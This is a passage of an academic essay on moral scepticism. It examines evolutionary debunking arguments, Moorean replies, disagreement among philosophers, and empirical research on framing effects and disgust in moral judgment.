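Joyce imagines someone who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then learns that somebody once slipped her a pill that causes this belief. She should stop trusting the belief until she has checked it in some other way, because the pill would have made it seem just as obvious if it were false. But she has not gained any evidence that Napoleon won. Moral debunkers think that everyone is in a similar position, because something unconnected with moral truth has made it seem wrong to torture a child for fun.

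If they are right, both replies to moral scepticism are weakened. A phenomenal conservative has an undercutting defeater for the appearance that torture is wrong. A Moorean's premise is less credible than it seemed, and she cannot restore its credibility by pointing out how sure she is, since the woman who took the pill is sure too.

A debunking explanation does not by itself support error theory, because it leaves open whether torture is wrong. An error theorist also needs an argument that there are no moral facts. The explanation helps that argument by weakening the support for the moral premise used against it. A sceptic who claims only that moral beliefs are unjustified can rely on the explanation alone.

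### What natural selection might explain

The most widely discussed explanation is evolutionary. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from judgments common across times and cultures, such as that people have reason to protect their families, repay kindness and shun those who harm them. People could in principle have valued the opposite, but creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach and kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel, in some primitive way, that help or grooming calls for help in return.

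In Street's view, natural selection directly shaped unreflective tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and these tendencies later influenced people's considered beliefs. She therefore does not claim that anyone inherits the belief that people should repay favours. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that circumstances called for killing other males' offspring, and females might not have held it against them. People's considered moral beliefs would presumably have been different too. Street is sceptical about the details of this account, and argues only about what would follow if something like it were true.

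### Street's conclusion and Joyce's

Street argues against the view that there are stance-independent truths about value:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced people's judgments about value.
2. If there are stance-independent truths about value, this influence is either related to them or unrelated to them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of these judgments are probably false, barring an extraordinary coincidence.
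4. If it is related, this must be because grasping these truths helped people's ancestors to reproduce, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So belief in stance-independent truths about value leads either to an implausible scepticism or to poor science.

She supports the third premise by comparing people to sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides carry them. They might arrive, but only by luck. A natural objection is that people, unlike the sailors, can steer by reasoning about their values. Street replies that people can assess some of their values only by relying on others, so if selection has contaminated them all, people have no uncontaminated values to reason from.

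The fourth premise concerns Derek Parfit's suggestion that natural selection favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street thinks there is a simpler and clearer explanation. Someone who feels that a favour calls for one in return will tend to return it, which helps her to reproduce whether or not she has any independent reason to do so. The feeling links a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling the hand away.

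Street is not a moral sceptic. She concludes that value depends on people's evaluative attitudes, which would explain why the two are related. A Moorean can agree with her and still use the premise that torture is wrong against error theory.

Joyce's conclusion is more threatening, because he argues that moral beliefs are unjustified. In outline:

1. People make moral judgments because doing so helped their ancestors to cooperate and reproduce.
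2. This explanation works equally well whether or not any moral judgment is true.
3. If the best explanation of a belief works equally well whether or not the belief is true, the belief is unjustified without independent evidence.
4. Nobody has independent evidence for moral beliefs.
5. So moral beliefs are unjustified.

The second premise does not follow from the first, because a belief can be useful because it is true. Someone who saw three lions enter a cave and two come out does well to believe that one is still inside, because the third lion is really there. Joyce needs to show that moral beliefs were useful for some reason other than their truth. That is plausible if moral facts are stance-independent, but less so if they consist in something like what helps people to live together, since our ancestors may then have benefited from getting those facts right.

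### Olson's use of the explanation

Olson expects Mooreans to say that some moral claim is more credible than his argument from queerness, and he answers them with an evolutionary explanation of moral belief. According to Sampson, Olson thinks selection favoured behaviour such as keeping agreements, returning favours and caring for one's family. People are often tempted to act otherwise when it would benefit them, and moral talk developed to enforce the favoured behaviour. The sight of suffering also distresses most people, which leads them to believe that harming the innocent is wrong. Cosker-Rowland reports in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons* that Olson concludes it is "far from clear" that people who take this into account are more certain that torture is wrong than that there are no moral truths.

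How far this helps Olson depends on how likely the explanation is to be right. Suppose, as before, that the claim about torture has a probability of 0.99 without the explanation and 0.5 if the explanation is right. In the earlier example, which gave each of two sceptical premises a probability of 0.8, the moral premise had to start above about 0.74 to end up more likely true than false. The explanation needs at least a 52 per cent chance of being right to push it below that level. But Sampson estimates that philosophers split evenly at best on each of Olson's main premises. If each gets a probability of 0.5 instead, the moral premise can start as low as 0.57, and the explanation needs about an 85 per cent chance of being right to push it below that. Olson could reply that 0.5 is too high for a debunked claim, especially one that he thinks entails the existence of strange facts, but he would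 still need more than a merely possible explanation.

Sampson makes a similar point without the numbers. He treats debunking explanations as higher-order evidence, or evidence about how well people have judged the evidence. He accepts that such evidence matters, but says that disagreement about debunking arguments is also higher-order evidence. He thinks that because philosophers are deadlocked over whether evolution debunks morality, the evolutionary explanation cannot overcome the moral premise's enormous initial advantage in plausibility.

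This is a reasonable defence, but Sampson goes too far when he says that attending to higher-order evidence further supports Moorean arguments. Doubts about a debunking explanation can restore some of the credibility it took from the moral premise, but they cannot make the premise more credible than it was at the start.

### Assuming that survival is good

Sampson describes a deadlock over whether believers in stance-independent moral truth may assume a moral claim in their reply. David Enoch assumes that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that promote survival. If survival is good, many of those beliefs will be roughly true, and people can correct the rest by reflection. The value of survival then explains why the beliefs and the moral facts agree, even if the facts do not cause anyone's beliefs.

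Erik Wielenberg's explanation is similar, but it assumes that people have rights. On his view, certain mental capacities are enough to give a creature rights, and a creature needs those same capacities to believe that it has rights. So any creature that believes it has rights is correct.

Street objects that such replies beg the question. Evolution would have led people to believe that survival is good whether or not it is, so that belief is itself under suspicion. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, agrees with Street that the reply may not assume it. She compares the reply to a dogmatist's reasoning that, since he knows he is right, any evidence against him must be misleading.

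Enoch's reply is not entirely circular, because a moral assumption could have led to a discouraging result. For example, if we assume that all people matter equally, the evolutionary story suggests that many of our feelings about strangers are unreliable. Similarly, people discovered optical illusions by using their eyes. But the possibility of a bad result does not entitle anyone to the assumption, and someone who doubts that evolved moral beliefs are accurate has no reason to grant that survival is good. Enoch has shown that if some basic moral beliefs are true, we may be able to explain how people came to have them. This is useful to a Moorean whose moral beliefs are still justified, but it does not restore their justification if the sceptic has already undermined it.

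Two other discussions bear on whether the assumption is necessary. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that believers in stance-independent truth have a tenable answer to Street whether a certain normative claim is true or false, so the argument does not rely on the disputed claim. But Skarsaune concludes only that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries these believers already had about moral knowledge, which may be serious. In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Michael Klenk supposes that evolution provides a defeater for all moral beliefs, and concludes that one proposal for answering such defeaters does not work for morality. He acknowledges that the supposition is controversial, and Vavova rejects it.

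### What a debunker can ask people to set aside

Vavova distinguishes two arguments from the claim that evolution influenced people's values to the conclusion that they should give those values up. One relies on the principle that a person can rationally keep a belief only with good reason to think it is true, and that reason must be independent of everything under suspicion. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a short summary of a dissertation, presents the challenge as the claim that even if there are objective moral truths, people have no good reason to think their evolved faculties are reliably connected to them.

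Vavova replies that this principle would also undermine perception. People can test their eyes against their ears, but if they set aside everything learned through the senses, including the theory of evolution, they have nothing left to test the senses with. The principle leads to a general scepticism that does not depend on any discovery about human origins.

Vavova thinks a debunker should use the weaker principle that a person cannot rationally keep a belief if she has good reason to think it is mistaken. Without such a reason, she may keep it. Phenomenal conservatives have reason to agree, since they already hold that an appearance justifies a belief unless there is reason for doubt. The debunker then needs evidence of error, and Vavova thinks that evolution provides none.

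Her argument is a dilemma. To show that evolution has probably misled people about morality, a debunker has to show that true moral beliefs differ from the beliefs that helped people's ancestors to reproduce. Most people accept this, but partly because of their moral beliefs. They may think, for example, that suspicion of people who look different was once useful and that racial discrimination is wrong. If the debunker lets people keep such beliefs, they can also keep the belief that pain is bad, and use it to explain why evolution led them roughly in the right direction. If people must set aside every moral belief, for all they know morality is about survival, and they cannot tell whether evolution has misled them. Vavova defends a dilemma of this kind at greater length in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*.

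A debunker can object that people often lose justification for a belief without gaining any evidence that it is false. Suppose a woman learns that a pill has made her believe that a distant planet has four moons. She knows nothing else about the planet, but she should give up the belief. Vavova could answer that the woman knows that a planet's moons have nothing to do with pills, whereas someone who has set aside all her moral beliefs does not know that right and wrong have nothing to do with survival. That difference is fair, but someone who thinks that morality could be about anything is not justified in being 99 per cent sure that torture is wrong either.

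Vavova has a good case that evolution does not show that moral beliefs are mistaken. It is less clear that she has answered the undercutting challenge, which matters most to a Moorean. Her best reply is that the debunker demands that we set aside every moral belief, and that we don't have to do so before there is evidence of error.

Vavova concludes that the more a debunking argument is meant to undermine, the weaker it is likely to be, but that modest ones can be strong. In one study, employers favoured CVs with stereotypically white names over otherwise identical CVs with stereotypically black names. People who learn this have good reason to doubt their first impressions of candidates, even without an evolutionary explanation of the bias, because they still believe that names are irrelevant to the job.

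A modest evolutionary argument might cast doubt on the belief that people owe more to their own children than to strangers, since selection favours parents who act on it. The claim about torture is less obviously suspect, because it covers every child, including those of enemies and rivals. However, Vavova reports Guy Kahane's argument that if selection produced concern for a few people, the extension of that concern to everyone is suspect too. Distress at the sight of suffering, which Olson discusses, could also explain why the concern is so broad.

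### Whether the argument spreads

Many critics say that evolutionary debunking would discredit too much. This objection is weak when applied to the senses, because the best evolutionary account of vision is that seeing a predator or a ripe fruit helps an animal when it is really there. Arithmetic is a harder case for the debunker. Someone who counts lions entering and leaving a cave benefits because one lion is still inside, and philosophers disagree about whether explaining this requires truths about numbers as well as lions. If it does not, a debunker who dismisses moral beliefs because their truth plays no part in explaining them may have to dismiss arithmetic too.

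Cosker-Rowland argues that believing in tables would have helped our ancestors even if there were only atoms arranged in the shape of tables. If a belief is debunked whenever it would have been useful even if false, nearly every belief is debunked. Debunkers do not accept that result, so they need a stricter standard.

Street herself extends her argument to reasons for belief. People take the fact that every tiger so far has eaten meat as a reason to believe that the next one will. She says this tendency helped them because it led to true beliefs about tigers, not because they perceived an independent truth about reasons. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a set of lecture notes, describes the common response that it would be crazy to suppose that what people have reason to believe depends on their attitudes. If the notes describe this response correctly,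 critics treat the conclusion about reasons for belief as a reason to reject Street's argument.

Vavova thinks the wider argument defeats itself. A debunker has to give people a reason to believe that they are mistaken about reasons for belief, but by the debunker's own account they cannot trust their judgment of that reason. Street might say that she only wants to show that stance-independence leads to absurdity. Vavova replies that Street still has to show that the sceptical conclusion follows, and so needs some principle about what people have reason to believe.

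Scarfone tries to limit his scepticism to morality by adopting constitutivism about reasons for belief. On this view, the standards for belief come from what it is to be a believer, so people do not need to detect independent facts about them. If he is right, a moral sceptic can say that evidence is a reason for belief without facing the same challenge. But the sceptic then has to explain why moral standards could not similarly come from what it is to be an agent.

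The objection that debunking arguments would also undermine non-moral beliefs therefore succeeds against any version that requires independent proof of reliability or rules out every belief that would have been useful even if false. It does not refute a debunker who can point to a specific difference between moral beliefs and others. For example, seeing a tiger depends on contact with a tiger, and nobody has described a comparable contact with wrongness.

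### A second shift against the debunker

Fuqua would answer the debunker as he answers the error theorist, by comparing premises. To reach Joyce's conclusion, a debunker has to be right about the evolutionary history, the irrelevance of moral truth to that history, the principle connecting a belief's origin to its justification, and the lack of independent evidence. A Moorean can say that these claims together are less credible than the claim that people are justified in believing torture is wrong.

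She has good support for part of this comparison. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses of Street and Joyce. *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* observes that debunkers have traditionally relied on stories about how moral faculties might have arisen, though it also proposes a better-supported style of debunking argument. The principle about a belief's origin is also open to question. People can be justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise does not explain why they believe it. A debunker can revise the principle to allow for this, but each revision gives critics something new to dispute.

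These replies are legitimate because none of them relies on torture seeming wrong. A Moorean would ignore the defeater if she argued that torture is so obviously wrong that the evolutionary explanation must be mistaken. That would be like using a thermometer's reading to show that the thermometer is not stuck.

The Moorean can use her original confidence to set a high standard for the debunker as long as the debunker offers only a speculation. People may ignore the bare possibility that they have taken a pill, and they should ask for strong evidence before giving up beliefs on which much else depends. But once there is good evidence for the debunker's explanation, she has to consider how well supported her belief would be without the appearance. If it would have hardly any support, repeating the shift will not help her.

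### Streumer's claim that nobody can believe error theory

Streumer offers a very different explanation of the shift's appeal. His theory denies all normative properties, including reasons for belief, and he thinks that this makes it impossible to believe:

1. Anyone who believes the theory believes it entails that there is no reason to believe it.
2. People cannot fail to believe what they believe their own beliefs entail.
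3. So anyone who believes the theory believes that there is no reason to believe it.
4. People cannot have a belief while believing that there is no reason for it.
5. So nobody can believe the theory.

This would not make the theory false, since there could be truths that nobody can believe. Streumer uses people's inability to believe the theory to challenge the rule that they should reject a theory if it conflicts with a much more plausible claim. According to Cosker-Rowland, Streumer considers two meanings of "plausible". If it means "seems true", the moral claim may seem truer merely because people cannot believe the theory. If it means "supported by reasons", then on Streumer's view there can be no reason to believe the theory, because people can have a reason to do only what they are able to do. Either way, the comparison would favour the moral claim even if the theory were true.

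Sampson says that critics have disputed both the claim that nobody can believe the theory and the claim that this would help Streumer. People sometimes fail to notice what their beliefs entail, but Streumer's second premise covers only entailments they have noticed. A harder case for him is a nervous passenger who admits that she has no reason to believe the plane will crash but seems to believe it anyway. Streumer could say that she is only afraid of a crash.

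Sampson's better objection is that being unable to believe one claim does not explain being very confident of another. Someone who could not believe Streumer's theory might still suspend judgment about whether it is wrong to burn a person alive for light to read by. Yet nearly everyone finds it extremely plausible that this is wrong. A simpler explanation is that the moral claim really is credible, which would also explain why the theory is so hard to believe.

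He also offers a way round Streumer's explanation. Streumer accepts that people can believe an error theory limited to morality, so unbelievability cannot explain why a Moorean shift against that theory seems persuasive. A Moorean can therefore use the claim about burning against the limited theory first. If this shift succeeds, there is at least one moral truth, and because moral truths are normative, Streumer's wider theory is false too.

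A further problem is that a Moorean can compare her premise with Streumer's premises, such as his principle about when two properties are identical, instead of with error theory itself. People can easily believe that principle, and many philosophers who reject it do so because of examples about triangles, not because they cannot believe his conclusion.

### The explanation from comfort

People might also find moral claims credible because it would be upsetting to give them up. Sampson finds a similar suggestion in Wouter Kalf's work on error theory and develops it. Someone who stopped believing that it is wrong to burn people alive might no longer see herself as a decent person, or might hate the thought that nobody could rightly condemn a murderer. If such wishful thinking makes the Moorean premise seem credible to her, she should trust the premise less.

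Sampson grants that many people would be distressed if they accepted error theory. But he reports Huemer's reply that some people have motives for accepting it. They may pride themselves on a hard-headed view of the world, dislike anything that reminds them of religion, or enjoy showing that cherished beliefs are mistaken. Philosophers can build careers on surprising conclusions. Morality is also demanding, so it might be a relief to learn that nobody has a duty to give away much of their money.

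Sampson concludes that the explanation applies to both sides "to an equal degree". He gives no evidence that the two kinds of motive are equally strong, and more people would probably be upset by error theory than relieved by it. Even if the motives were equally strong, bias on both sides would be a reason to trust both sides less, and would not restore the credibility of the moral premise.

A better reason to doubt the explanation is that wishing something were true does not usually make it seem obvious. Many people would like to live for ever, but few find it obvious that they will. Another is that torture initially seems wrong even to the error theorists Sampson has met, although their self-image and reputations may give them a motive to see it otherwise. Comfort may explain why some people refuse to examine their moral beliefs, but not why torture seems wrong to people who have examined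 theirs and would rather reject them.

### Switching to a premise about reasons for belief

A Moorean worried about debunking can switch to Sampson's premise that a vivid memory of having toast for breakfast is a reason to believe one had it. This premise is a problem for Olson and Streumer, who deny all irreducibly normative truths.

Olson's explanation does not extend easily to this premise. He says that moral talk developed to stop people from pursuing their own interests at the expense of others. Sampson replies that people are not often tempted to believe something they think the evidence is against, so they have little need for a similar check on their beliefs. Distress at other people's suffering does not explain the premise either. Olson therefore needs another explanation. Street's account of the tigers may be one, since people whose memories and past observations guided their beliefs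 would have done better than people who ignored them.

To use the premise about toast against an error theory limited to morality, a Moorean has to argue that either moral reasons and reasons for belief both exist or neither does. Terence Cuneo argues for this claim. He thinks anyone who denies that there are reasons for belief either defeats their own position or has to accept that there is no reason to believe it. Cuneo adds that such a person faces radical scepticism and cannot offer arguments for anything.

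Cosker-Rowland's version of the argument runs:

1. Moral error theory implies that no normative reason is categorical.
2. Epistemic reasons for belief exist only if some normative reasons are categorical.
3. Epistemic reasons for belief do exist.
4. So some normative reasons are categorical.
5. So moral error theory is false.

A reason is categorical if it applies to people whatever they want. Anyone who sees a child drowning has a moral reason to help, whatever their goals. Epistemic reasons, which bear on whether a belief is true, seem to be categorical too. Anyone who knows about dinosaur bones has a reason to believe that dinosaurs existed, even if they would rather not believe it.

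To support the third premise, Cosker-Rowland argues that knowing something requires justification for believing it, and justification requires a reason. So if anyone knows anything, there are epistemic reasons. A person who is thinking knows that there is thought, and no debunking explanation could show that she is mistaken, because she cannot falsely believe that there is thought. The resulting Moorean argument avoids Olson's evolutionary explanation and does better than the argument about torture on McPherson's indicators, since hardly anyone believes that nobody knows anything.

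### What an error theorist can answer

An error theorist could say that epistemic reasons depend on people's goals. Hilary Kornblith proposes that everyone has reason to follow the evidence because true beliefs help people get what they want, whatever that is. Cosker-Rowland answers with the case of Ella, who wants only peace of mind and can have it only by avoiding distressing facts. If she has excellent evidence that her father has cancer, she seems to have some reason to believe it, even if believing it would only make her miserable.

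Alternatively, evidence may not involve anything irreducibly normative. Perhaps a fact is a reason to believe a claim just by making the claim more probable. Cosker-Rowland objects that being in one's office slightly raises the probability of dying there, but does not seem to be a reason to believe that one will. An error theorist can reply that it is a tiny reason. Requiring a reason to make the claim highly probable raises a different problem. A man who has taken his wife's birth control pills is very unlikely to be pregnant, but his taking them is no reason to believe that he is not. A definition based on both how much a fact raises the probability and how high the probability ends up might avoid both problems.

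Cosker-Rowland argues that such a definition would face the same objections that error theorists raise against defining moral reasons in terms of happiness or desire. If error theorists refuse to let anyone revise the ordinary idea of morality, they cannot consistently revise the ordinary idea of evidence. This is a serious challenge, but the two ideas may differ. A reason that bound the torturer only if he had certain desires might hardly count as a moral reason, whereas a scientist could probably go on using evidence much as before if it consisted only of facts about probability.

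Olson and Streumer more boldly deny that there are irreducible reasons for belief. They can point out that a theory may be true, and an argument for it sound, even if nobody has such a reason to believe it. They can also accept that people know things, if knowledge requires only something like a true belief from a reliable source. Cosker-Rowland's starting point, that a thinker knows there is thought, is almost certain, but the argument also depends on four less certain claims: that knowledge requires justification, that justification requires reasons, that these reasons are categorical, and that error theorists must reject all categorical reasons. If each claim has a probability of 0.9 and they are independent, the probability that all four are true is only about 0.66.

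But denying irreducible reasons for belief makes it harder to debunk the Moorean premise. When Olson says that evolution makes moral claims less credible, he seems to mean that people should be less confident of them. On his own theory, this "should" cannot express an irreducible reason, so he has to explain credibility in some other way, perhaps through probability or the reliability of a belief's source. If that explanation works, he can use debunking arguments and count a memory of toast as evidence without accepting irreducible normativity. But he will then have to say why a similar explanation could not make it true that torture is wrong.

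## Answering conflict and instability in moral intuitions

Vavova thinks people may keep their moral beliefs until they have good reason to think some of them mistaken. Conflicting intuitions can provide such a reason without any theory about evolution. If an act seems wrong to one person and permissible to another, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. Someone has probably also made a mistake if their judgment changes with the wording of a question, or if they have several intuitions that cannot all be true. To use these conflicts against the claim that torturing a child for fun is wrong, a sceptic must show that they bear on the reliability of intuitions as clear as that one.

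### When two people's intuitions conflict

Eating meat seems wrong to Thelma but not to Louise. Phenomenal conservatives say that each has some justification for her belief. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral scepticism notes that once they learn of their disagreement, it is less plausible that both can keep their beliefs without offering any reason.

Louise's intuition can act as either kind of defeater for Thelma. If Louise is a good judge of moral questions, her opinion is evidence that eating meat is permissible, which rebuts Thelma's belief. The disagreement also shows that at least one careful person's intuition on this question is wrong, which undercuts Thelma's trust in her own. She cannot restore that trust by noting how strongly eating meat seems wrong to her, because Louise's opposing intuition may be just as strong. *Moral intuitionism, disagreement, and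 the prudent conscience* treats this as the chief problem for versions of intuitionism that judge intuitions only by how things seem to the people who have them.

Huemer accepts that disagreement can defeat an intuition, as it can defeat a perception. *Moral Knowledge* gives the example of someone who seems to see a glass of water, and who has a further reason for doubt if a dozen other people in the room say it isn't there. Huemer advises weighing conflicting intuitions by how reliable each is likely to be, and he counts wide agreement in an intuition's favour. Thelma and Louise could ask whether either of them is wrong about what animals feel, or whether Louise's fondness for steak is affecting her judgment.

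Crisp, in *Intuitionism and Disagreement*, argues that people should suspend judgment about their intuitions when others who are equally well placed to judge deny them. Phenomenal conservatives can accept this, since they hold that intuitions justify beliefs only when there are no defeaters. But they then have to admit that intuition justifies fewer moral beliefs than people suppose.

Defenders of moral knowledge often blame disagreement on ignorance, self-interest or a lack of imagination. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, points out that it is harder to blame these faults for disagreement among moral philosophers, who have more time than almost anyone to overcome them. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports professional philosophers' answers to the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020. Forty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat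 is ordinarily permissible, while 26 per cent favoured vegetarianism and 18 per cent veganism. Asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, 56 per cent said no and 22 per cent said yes.

### Whether anyone disagrees about torture

According to conciliationism, a person who learns that an equally able and well-informed judge disagrees with her should suspend judgment or move significantly towards the other view. Sampson sets out how sceptics use it:

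1. If conciliationism is true, people should suspend judgment about any moral claim that their equals dispute.
2. Conciliationism is true.
3. Their equals dispute a very large proportion of their moral beliefs.
4. So people should suspend judgment about a very large proportion of their moral beliefs.

As Sampson says, this would affect most interesting moral and political views but not all moral beliefs. Philosophers hardly disagree about whether pain is bad or whether a crying baby deserves punishment for waking someone from a nap, and the same is true of the claim about torture.

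However, error theorists deny that torture is wrong, and some of them are excellent philosophers. Their disagreement with the rest of us is different from Thelma and Louise's, because torture seems wrong to the error theorists Sampson has met. They have the same intuition as everyone else but reject it because of a theory. Their dissent is therefore little evidence that intuitions about torture conflict, but it is evidence that the theory deserves to be taken seriously. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many informed people accept the theory.

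Few philosophers accept it. In the PhilPapers survey, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. A more detailed question, which 1,024 philosophers answered, gave these results:

| View of morality | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% |
| Error theory | 5.3% |
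| Other | 17.9% |

The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because respondents could choose more than one view. Most anti-realists are not error theorists. Constructivists, for example, think that moral truths depend on people's attitudes or on some procedure of reasoning, and can agree that torture is wrong. Error theory has about as little support as scepticism about the external world (5.4 per cent) and less than the view that no objects have parts (8.2 per cent). This helps to answer McPherson's worry that error theory has more support than scepticism about the external world, although his point was about people without philosophical training.

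The survey also gives some support to Sampson's argument that disagreement counts against error theorists more than against their opponents. Non-naturalists and error theorists, who together make up about a third of respondents, are the philosophers most likely to accept Olson's premise that moral facts involve irreducible normativity. But most non-naturalists reject his other premise, that irreducible normativity is suspicious.

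Sampson also argues that the sceptic's appeal to conciliationism undermines itself. Many epistemologists reject conciliationism, so by its own standard nobody should be confident of it. David Christensen, who defends it, admits this. Adam Elga replies that conciliationism should not apply to itself, because a method would be incoherent if following it could require people to abandon it. Sampson answers that Elga's defence is controversial too, so a conciliationist cannot confidently rely on it.

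This objection works against a sceptic who claims to know that conciliationism is true, but it does less to restore anyone's confidence in contested moral beliefs. Thelma can be troubled by her disagreement with Louise without being sure of conciliationism, as long as disagreement is some evidence of error, which Sampson himself assumes when he uses disagreement against Olson. By that weaker standard, Thelma should be less sure about meat and Olson less sure about his premises, but a person who thinks that torture is wrong has little reason to change her mind.

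### Judgments that depend on wording and order

Disagreement is less threatening if people can explain it by someone else's mistake. It is harder to do this when a person finds that she would have given a different answer herself if someone had told her the same story in different words. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose argument about the proportion of false moral beliefs came up earlier, also has an argument based on framing. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

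1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions need inferential confirmation to be justified.
2. Wherever framing effects influence moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So moral intuitions that people form in those circumstances need inferential confirmation to be justified.

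Inferential confirmation means support from other beliefs. If the argument works and applies to torture, the fact that torture seems wrong cannot justify anyone's belief that it is wrong.

In an early experiment, reported in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read versions worded in terms of killing, and half read versions with the same outcomes worded in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced their answers. In the trolley case, for example, people were more willing to divert the trolley when the question described this as saving five people than as killing one. A second study varied the order and context of the dilemmas. Order affected answers to the trolley case only when the preceding dilemmas were similar to it.

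Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers do better. In one pair of cases, a person's survival depends on a vest, and someone either kills that person by acting or fails to save them. The table shows how many participants judged the act and the omission morally equal, depending on which case they read first.

| Group | Act first | Omission first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
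| Non-academics | 44% | 33% | 11 points |
| Academics outside philosophy | 42% | 23% | 19 points |
| Philosophers | 38% | 25% | 13 points |
| People with a PhD in ethics | 38% | 17% | 21 points |

The order of the cases even affected which general principles philosophers accepted. Of those who first read cases in which someone's death was a side effect of saving others, 62 per cent agreed that killing a person as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. Only 46 per cent agreed among those who first read cases of killing as a means. Among non-academics the difference was 7 points and in the opposite direction. In their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that expertise did not remove these order effects, so philosophers cannot assume that their own judgments are unaffected.

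### How often framing changes a judgment

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, objects to Sinnott-Armstrong's second premise. An intuition can be subject to a framing effect and still be reliable if the effect seldom changes it. The relevant measure is the probability that a person would have made the opposite judgment if the frame alone had been different.

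Demaree-Cotton estimates how often the order of cases affects moral judgments by comparing two groups in an experiment. In a study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man sells a car and lies to the buyer about a likely defect. Of the participants who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88 per cent judged that lying to a friend was worse than lying to a stranger. Of those who first read a version in which the buyer was a friend, 66 per cent did. The difference is 22 points, so Demaree-Cotton estimates a 22 per cent chance that a participant's judgment depended on the order, and a 78 per cent chance that it did not.

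Across the studies Demaree-Cotton examined, the chance that a judgment would have stayed the same averaged about 80 per cent, ranging from 60 to 96 per cent. This average excludes cases in which researchers found no significant effect. Sinnott-Armstrong says a belief is unjustified if the believer should put the probability of error as high as 45 per cent. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 per cent stability is probably enough for some initial justification, though she admits her intuition about this is not very strong.

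The estimate may be too optimistic. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that earlier studies compared different groups of people, and argue that such comparisons alone cannot accurately measure the size of framing effects. If some people change their minds one way and others the opposite way, the changes partly cancel out. In the study about the car, at least 22 per cent of people would have judged differently in the other order, but the figures are compatible with as many as 46 per cent, with 34 per cent changing one way and 12 per cent the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed different frames to the same people and concluded that their results strengthen the argument from framing effects.

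Several irrelevant influences may also affect a person at once. If three of them each have an independent 20 per cent chance of changing her judgment, the chance that none does is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Demaree-Cotton replies that nobody has studied how such influences combine. It is also unclear whether everyone is unreliable a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are unreliable all the time. The second would be more worrying for anyone who might belong to that fifth.

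### Whether framing affects the claim about torture

Far fewer people could change their minds between wordings when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 99 per cent of people judged torture wrong under each of two wordings, the judgements of at most 2 per cent could depend on which wording they were given, even if changes in opposite directions cancel out. So near-unanimity under every wording would be strong evidence that framing does not decide whether torture seems wrong.

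None of the experiments that Demaree-Cotton lists tested such a claim. Most used dilemmas with no obvious right answer. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect, or none, on strongly held attitudes and extreme cases. Demaree-Cotton infers that it may also have little effect on clear moral judgments, but says this needs testing. Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would alter his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child. He is very likely right, since it is hard to think of a neutral description of torturing a child for fun that would make it seem permissible.

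Even so, framing could affect how wrong torture seems. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can alter the strength of an intuition even if its content stays the same. This matters to Huemer, who measures prima facie justification by obviousness, and to a Moorean, who needs her premise to be more credible than the sceptic's. But a small change in strength is unlikely to determine whether the wrongness of torture is more credible than a principle about property identity. Such a change is a bigger problem for someone using fairly weak intuitions to choose between two moral theories.

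McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that framing would cause trouble for moral judgments even if it had only small effects on a minority of them. Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, could say that a person who knows about these effects needs a reason to think her belief about torture is not one of the unreliable ones. She has such a reason if the belief is clear, widely shared and stable under different descriptions. Demaree-Cotton argues, much as Ballantyne and Thurow do about the light in the factory, that having this reason removes a ground for doubting her intuition without turning her belief into an inference.

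A stable intuition can still be false. The prejudiced man discussed earlier might also give the same answer under every wording. Passing this test protects the claim about torture from the argument about framing, but not from a debunking explanation on which torture would seem wrong to everyone under any description.

### The disgust experiments

Other psychologists tried to change moral judgments by making people feel disgusted. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt reported that people judged actions more harshly when the description contained an ordinary word they had been hypnotized to find disgusting. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that people exposed to a foul smell also made harsher judgments. If feelings with no connection to an action can make it seem worse, perhaps people's horror at torture is also a poor guide to whether torture is wrong.

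Later work greatly weakened this evidence. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of whether irrelevant disgust makes moral judgments harsher. The average effect was very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared when they corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results and leave out negative ones. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, describes a similar contrast in psychology more generally. Many experiments in which a subtle cue was supposed to influence judgments have failed to replicate, while the research on framing still looks solid.

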